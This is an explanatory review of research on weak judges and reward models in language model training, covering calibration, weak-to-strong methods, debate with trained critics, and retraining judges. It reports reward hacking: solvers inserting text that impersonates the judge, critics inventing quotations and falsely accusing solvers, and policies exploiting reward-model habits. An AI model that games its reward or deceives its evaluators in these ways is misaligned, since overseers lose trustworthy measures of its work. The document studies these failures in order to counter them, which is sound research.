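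Confidence weights didn't help when the judge had to score responses unlike its training data. Afzali and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on its own new responses, which a 500-million-parameter judge labelled during training. On HH-RLHF, the student reached 55.1% with weights and 56.3% without them. A student trained with another 500-million-parameter reward model, which had not been trained on the first judge's offline data, reached 85.3%, so the judge's small size was not the main problem. Afzali and colleagues attribute the first judge's failure to having learned only from older responses, which would make its confidence unreliable too.

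Deliberately harmful labels also made the student less harmless, even with weighting. When Afzali and colleagues raised the share of such labels in the judge's training data from 5% to 20%, the student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it. Weighting reduced the damage at the higher levels but didn't prevent it, because a judge that has learned a harmful preference can assign it high confidence.

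### Checking a judge's calibration

A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the usual failure, in which a judge's stated confidence is well above its accuracy. A score between 0 and 1 is calibrated only if it matches accuracy in this way, and this applies to the weight that Afzali and colleagues call well calibrated.

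A developer can run the test on a small set of pairs with trusted labels. In this invented example, the developer sorts 200 pairs by the judge's stated probability and divides them into four groups of 50.

| Average stated probability | Correct labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 26 of 50 (52%) | 3 points |
| 0.65 | 28 of 50 (56%) | 9 points |
| 0.80 | 32 of 50 (64%) | 16 points |
| 0.95 | 38 of 50 (76%) | 19 points |

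The expected calibration error is the average difference across groups, weighted by group size, and here it is about 12 points. With 50 pairs in each group, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so only the last two differences are clear. The Brier score doesn't need groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't.

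*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) corrects probabilities with Platt scaling, among other methods. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, both fitted to the trusted labels. For a judge that compares scores, the log-odds are the score gap, and the second number should be zero if the order of the responses doesn't matter. Multiplying the gap by 0.4 roughly fits the example. The weight for a gap of 3 then falls from 0.91 to 0.54, and the weight for a gap of 0.4 falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The confident pair now counts 6.7 times as much as the doubtful one, up from 4.6 times, because the original formula had pushed many large gaps close to the maximum weight.

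This correction can't change which labels the judge is most confident about. If the judge is most confident when it prefers long, wrong answers, those pairs keep the largest weights. Li also describes a version that adds features of the pair to the formula, such as its topic. A developer could add the difference in length, but would first have to suspect that length was the problem and have enough trusted labels to measure its effect.

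A developer with access to a better judge can use it on the doubtful pairs instead of giving them small weights. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the other pairs to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, they sent 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. About 100 trusted labels were enough to choose the threshold if the choice allowed for sampling error. Using a cautious estimate of accuracy instead of the measured accuracy reduced the risk of losing more than 2 points from about 45% to about 5%.

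### Weighting judges by their record

Trusted labels can also show how much weight each judge in a group deserves. If the judges err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that is right half the time gets zero. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, which reverses its votes and makes it as useful as the one that is right 70% of the time.

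Li adjusts the formula for small samples by adding one to both the number of correct verdicts and the number of wrong ones. A judge with 7 correct verdicts out of 10 gets ln(8/4), or 0.69, while one with 140 out of 200 gets ln(141/61), or 0.84.

Li argues against discarding poor judges because the formula can use them. On four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges, calibrated probabilities from the full panel had a lower average loss than those from the five most accurate judges. The largest difference was on RewardBench 2, where the loss was 0.006 with the full panel and 0.013 with the top five. Both groups gave the correct answer a probability of about 99%, so this was not a severe test of judges that share many errors. Li also used half of each benchmark's correct labels for calibration and didn't train a policy on the results.

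### Letting the student choose its teachers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) lets the student learn the weights without trusted labels. It studies distribution shift, where the teachers learn from one kind of data but have to label another. Ordinary training on weak labels often fails here. A student trained this way was less accurate than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

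Their method, RAVEN, trains several teachers that differ only in their random starting values. The student first learns from the examples on which all the teachers agree, with equal weights. It then trains on every example, and each step updates both the student and the teachers' weights, which must add up to 1. In classification, the loss is:

loss = sum over teachers of (weight × cost)

In RAVEN, a teacher's loss is the average cross-entropy between its labels and the student's predictions, and training moves weight towards the teacher with the lowest loss. Suppose the student always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8. A fully confident teacher that agrees with the student on 90% of examples has a loss of 0.36, and one that agrees on 70% has a loss of 0.64. A third teacher that always agrees, but gives the answer a probability of only 0.7, also has a loss of 0.64. RAVEN therefore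 rewards teachers for agreeing with the student and for being confident, whether or not their labels are correct.

The theory behind RAVEN assumes that the teachers' combined prediction is usually close to the best teacher's. If most teachers share a mistake, the student learns it during the first stage and then gives more weight to the teachers that made it.

In practice, the student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher. Across three image datasets, average PGR was 0.02 with one teacher, 0.10 with three equally weighted teachers and 0.16 with RAVEN. Training only on the best teacher gave 0.15, but a developer couldn't identify that teacher without correct labels. RAVEN tended to choose the wrong teacher when the teachers' accuracies differed more, which is also when a wrong choice matters more.

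Jeon and colleagues also tested preference training with three Qwen teachers of 500 million parameters and a student of 7 billion. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the student's responses after this training to those from before it.

| Teachers' data → student's data | One teacher | Three teachers, equal weights | RAVEN | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness → harmlessness | 61.4% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% |
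| Summaries → human-like conversation | 67.9% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 83.0% |
| Harmlessness → harmlessness | 61.5% | 61.4% | 63.6% | 67.0% |

RAVEN did best each time, beating equal weights by 1.3 to 2.3 points. The harmlessness tests used 1,000 prompts, which gives each result a margin of error of about 3 points, so the consistent order is better evidence than any single difference.

The explanation for classification doesn't carry over directly to preference training, because the ordinary DPO loss doesn't contain the teachers' weights. Jeon and colleagues therefore changed the margin. If p is the probability that the weighted teachers give to the preferred response, the new margin is:

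margin = p × gain of the preferred response − (1 − p) × gain of the rejected response

A small increase in p changes this margin in proportion to the sum of the two gains. The student can lower its loss by favouring more confident teachers when that sum is positive and less confident ones when it is negative. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, which makes the sum negative. The weights may therefore depend on how far both probabilities have moved rather than on which teacher is right.

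### Using weak labels only where the student lacks knowledge

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) ignore the weak label when the student probably knows the answer. They train the student to predict whether its own answer is correct, using a separate dataset with known answers. If the student predicts at least an 80% chance that its answer is correct, it trains on that answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues also lets a student follow its own answers, but doesn't test whether those answers are likely to be right.

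The table shows the PGR of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student on three question-answering datasets. The student learned from ARC, a set of science questions, to predict its own knowledge.

| Teacher and dataset | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
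| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The knowledge predictions account for much of the improvement. With the Qwen teacher on CosmosQA, removing them reduced PGR from 0.45 to 0.21, while removing the adjustment towards similar questions reduced it to 0.38.

The method needs correct answers to some questions in advance, and what the student learns from them has to apply to the new task. For predictors trained on ARC, the AUC was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It fell to 0.64 on Winogrande, a test of common sense, and to 0.48, no better than guessing, on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Even a predictor trained on GSM8K itself reached only 0.69. The student is therefore worst at recognising its own mistakes on hard tasks, where a weak teacher is also most likely to be wrong.

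All of these questions had a correct answer. Lang and colleagues did not test the method on preferences between open-ended responses, where it is less clear what it would mean for the student to know the answer.

### Choosing which tokens to learn from

A pair can also contain both useful and useless parts. If a judge rejects a long solution because of one wrong number, DPO lowers the probability of the whole solution, including the correct steps. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy on only the most informative tokens.

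One method trains a small model by DPO and scores each token by how much that training raised its log-probability. It keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one. A stronger policy then learns to raise the average log-probability of the first group relative to the second. The original labels still determine which response counts as preferred, so token selection can't correct a wrong label.

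The method, SePO, was the only one of five to improve a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model when trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset with relatively low-quality responses. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 12.0% to 13.6% with SePO and fell to 10.6% with DPO. SePO also differs from DPO in that it uses no reference model and averages over tokens. SimPO, which shares both features, reduced the win rate to 11.4%, so these features alone don't explain the improvement.

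On the higher-quality UltraFeedback data, selecting tokens mainly showed that most were unnecessary. A 7-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on half the tokens had a win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, another instruction-following benchmark, and using more tokens gave about 14.7%. Selection worked less well for mathematics and programming, where SePO came first in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning.

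SePO doesn't need token-level labels, but its small model needs enough preference data to identify the important tokens. When the small model was trained on less than 40% of UltraFeedback, a 1.1-billion-parameter policy became worse than it was before training. Stronger policies needed more accurate token selection, so the minimum rose to 50% of the data for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 70% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

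## Can the judge be strengthened during training instead?

A developer can make a judge harder to exploit during training, either by giving it more help with each verdict or by retraining it on the policy's latest responses. Conservative targets, limits on the policy's movement and confidence weights reduce the effect of the judge's errors, whereas these two methods try to reduce the errors themselves. Both have delayed or weakened exploitation in experiments, but neither has eliminated it. Helping the judge takes extra computation, and retraining it usually takes new trusted labels.

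### Training a critic alongside the policy

In debate training, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. The hope is that a judge too weak to find a flaw can still recognise it once a critic has pointed it out.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers used the known answers to measure results but not to train the policy.

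Each debate has three steps.

1. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads all of this and gives eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer is correct.

The solver's reward, r, is the share of verdicts that accept the answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts accept it, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critique that exceeds the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess. The same policy plays both roles under different instructions and learns from both. It can reason privately before writing, but the judge sees only the finished text. The baseline has no critic, and the judge sees only the solution.

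After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first response. The critic exists to make the reward more accurate, so they don't mind if it sometimes argues dishonestly, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

### Measuring whether the judge still works

A judge's plain accuracy can hide exploitation, because a judge that accepts everything looks good when most answers are correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness:

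MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. The table shows a hypothetical judge assessing 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, before and after a policy learns to exploit it.

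| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 85% | 0.63 |
| After | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 74% | 0.29 |

The policy's reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.94, although it solves exactly as many problems as before.

### Results with and without the critic

Without the critic, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With the critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. Validation accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when the policy trained on true answers.

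The critic therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. This measure is stricter than the usual PGR, which starts from the weak model's own performance. When the gap is measured from the judge's 66.7%, the baseline recovers 56% of it and debate recovers 76%.

The evidence that debate reached a higher peak is moderately strong. Kenton and colleagues pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs and calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate also used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two roles stable. A policy that learns more slowly should take longer to exploit its judge, so this may explain part of the delay.

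The solutions show a clearer difference. In the baseline, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to insert such comments, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

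Simpler ways of helping the judge didn't work. The solver exploited the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall more steeply afterwards. Preliminary debates with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn along with the solver. This conclusion isn't settled, because they also cite a best-of-n experiment by Gould and colleagues in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising that critic added little.

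### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, which made the judge unlikely to solve the problems on its own. The policy exploited the weakened judge faster, but it helped to add a round in which the solver replies to the critic before the judge decides.

With the weakened judge, MCC and accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With both, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge had been with only a critique. Adding a rebuttal did not help the standard judge in preliminary tests.

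However, the arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. The extra round improved the reward but did not make either side honest.

### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic trained to win can exploit the judge, as a solver can. In early runs without word limits, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Adding word limits prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error in full.

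Even instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received no reward for doing so.

When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, so a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its verdict too rarely.

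Wells and colleagues (2026) found more serious exploitation in a concurrent experiment. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes approved the solution in the first and called it incorrect in the second.

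Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues' policy could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to make the task harder. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both the solver and the critic still had much to learn about the mathematics itself.

The length of the critiques is another likely reason. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, well above the maximum of 150 set by Kenton and colleagues, whose critic also exploited the judge when it could write at length. Both experiments therefore indicate that an unrestricted critic tends to mislead a weak judge.

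Wells and colleagues' solver could still improve because its training depended on differences in reward between solutions. Suppose a misled judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct answers, but a correct answer still receives six times as much reward on average as a wrong one. A solver that learns to get wrong answers accepted is more harmful, because it removes that difference.

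*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for a critic to help a weak judge when neither is being trained. The critic must classify answers more accurately than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Wells and colleagues' Llama judge seems not to have met the second condition.

People may be better than weak models at correcting their judgments through debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with human judges that involved no training. The judges were selected so that about half held a false belief about the topic, and reading a debate raised the group's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from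 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

### Retraining the judge on the policy's latest responses

The other approach is to update the judge as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested the usual way of doing this, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers.

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
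2. The gold model labels the preferred response in each pair.
3. The researchers train a new reward model on the labels.
4. They train the policy against the new reward model, then repeat the loop.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

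Training each new reward model on the labels from every round worked best. The last reward model then had 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, which would help in any case. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 labels also did much better than the first, so labelling newer responses helps even without more labels.

Correcting the judge doesn't necessarily repair the policy. When each round continued training the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model avoided this problem but discarded the earlier policy training.

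### What do the new labels cost?

Labelling cost depends on how well the developer chooses which pairs of responses to label. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model estimated which response in each possible pair was better. The researchers requested a label for the pair on which those estimates varied most.

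With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. At Lambert's minimum estimate of a dollar per human label, that would save at least $180,000. But a reward model that simulated human choices both supplied the labels and measured the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the policy would satisfy people. Choosing pairs by disagreement also has the weakness of every ensemble, because it will collect few labels on a mistake that all 100 networks share.

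Frequent updates don't guarantee stability either. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive amount to the training signal for every response.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reweight old comparisons instead of collecting new labels. They give a comparison more weight if the current policy is more likely to write responses like the ones being compared. This made the reward model more accurate and improved the final policy. However, reweighting can't add information about kinds of response that are missing from the old data.

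Labels that a model generates for itself are a riskier substitute. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that they often fail to produce a reliable judge and that human preference data remains necessary.

### New exploits after retraining

Removing known exploits from a judge may only lead the policy to others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write replies in counselling conversations. They listed the habits that its reward model had encouraged, such as starting replies with "Okay", and built about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the rejected response showed at least one of these habits. They then retrained the reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000.

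A policy trained against the new reward model exploited it too, mostly in different ways. Scores on an external counselling benchmark rose and then fell, as before. The new pairs came from an automatic rule instead of fresh human judgements, so the experiment tested the correction of known faults rather than the full relabelling loop.

The alternative was to correct the reward throughout training. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses and looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can then add one penalty to a list. Another model checks every response against the list, and each habit it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. The table shows scores on external benchmarks after 200 steps.

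| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline by more than half, but didn't prevent it. They can act only on habits that have already appeared in several responses. On the creative writing task, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training without penalties. Another model can easily notice that repetition, but would find it harder to spot a convincing mistake in a long argument.

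### Comparing these methods with conservative ones

These experiments don't show whether strengthening the judge works better than limiting the policy, because Kenton and colleagues didn't compare their critic with a KL penalty, an ensemble or a retrained judge. They argue that debate is more likely to keep working as models improve, because a stronger policy also makes a stronger critic. But their results suggest that a stronger critic may also be better at misleading the judge.

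The methods also have different trade-offs. A conservative target or KL penalty adds little computation and needs no trusted labels, but limits what the policy can learn from correct verdicts. A critic needs no trusted labels either, but half of each training batch goes to the critic's role and the policy takes longer to reach its peak. Retraining the judge can correct a systematic error that no distance penalty would remove, provided the new labels come from someone who doesn't share that error.

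Developers often combine the two kinds of defence. The relabelling experiment kept a small KL penalty throughout, and Asghari and colleagues penalised movement away from an average of the policy's recent parameters.

### Deciding when to stop without true answers

When developers have no true answers to measure accuracy against, keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than reaching a slightly higher peak. If training had stopped at the right step in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, accuracy would have been only about two percentage points lower than with debate. But a developer who saw only the rising reward would have continued past the peak. Checking held-out verdicts from the same judge would not reveal the decline, and early stopping on fixed weak labels has the same problem.

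A small sample of trusted labels can detect a collapse in accuracy but not a gradual decline. Suppose a policy's accuracy is about 73% and the developer checks 200 responses at each of two checkpoints. The measured change has a margin of error of about 9 points. Reducing that margin to 2.1 points, the size of the critic's advantage, would take about 3,400 responses per checkpoint.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints adds another error. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 73% and each is tested on a sample of 200, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 6 points more accurate than it is. This does no harm if accuracy is flat across checkpoints, but if it has a narrow peak, the noise can lead the developer to choose a checkpoint well past it.

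Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. At least 1,700 of the 3,400 responses would still need trusted labels, and Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice.

Trusted labels are more informative about the judge than about the policy's accuracy. In the invented example with 100 answers, accuracy stays at 70%, so measuring it would show no change. But the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts rises from 33% to 83%, and this 50-point rise is far larger than the margin of error of about 22 points.

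The checked responses have to come from the current policy. *EvoRS* (2026) makes this point about reward models generally, and Baldo and colleagues' experiment illustrates it. Their original reward model was 78.5% accurate on a fixed test set and their retrained one was 78.6% accurate, and policies exploited both.

Even a current sample can miss a rare exploit. If an exploit appears in 1% of responses, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including it. At 0.1%, the chance is only 18%, although reinforcement learning may already be making the exploit more common. Checking the responses with the highest rewards would improve the odds of finding it, but that sample couldn't also be used to estimate average quality.

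For tasks with no clear right answer, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and reserving a more powerful judge to check the results. This check would fail if the stronger judge shared the weaker one's faults, as the gold judge apparently did in Liu and colleagues' experiment with reasoning judges.
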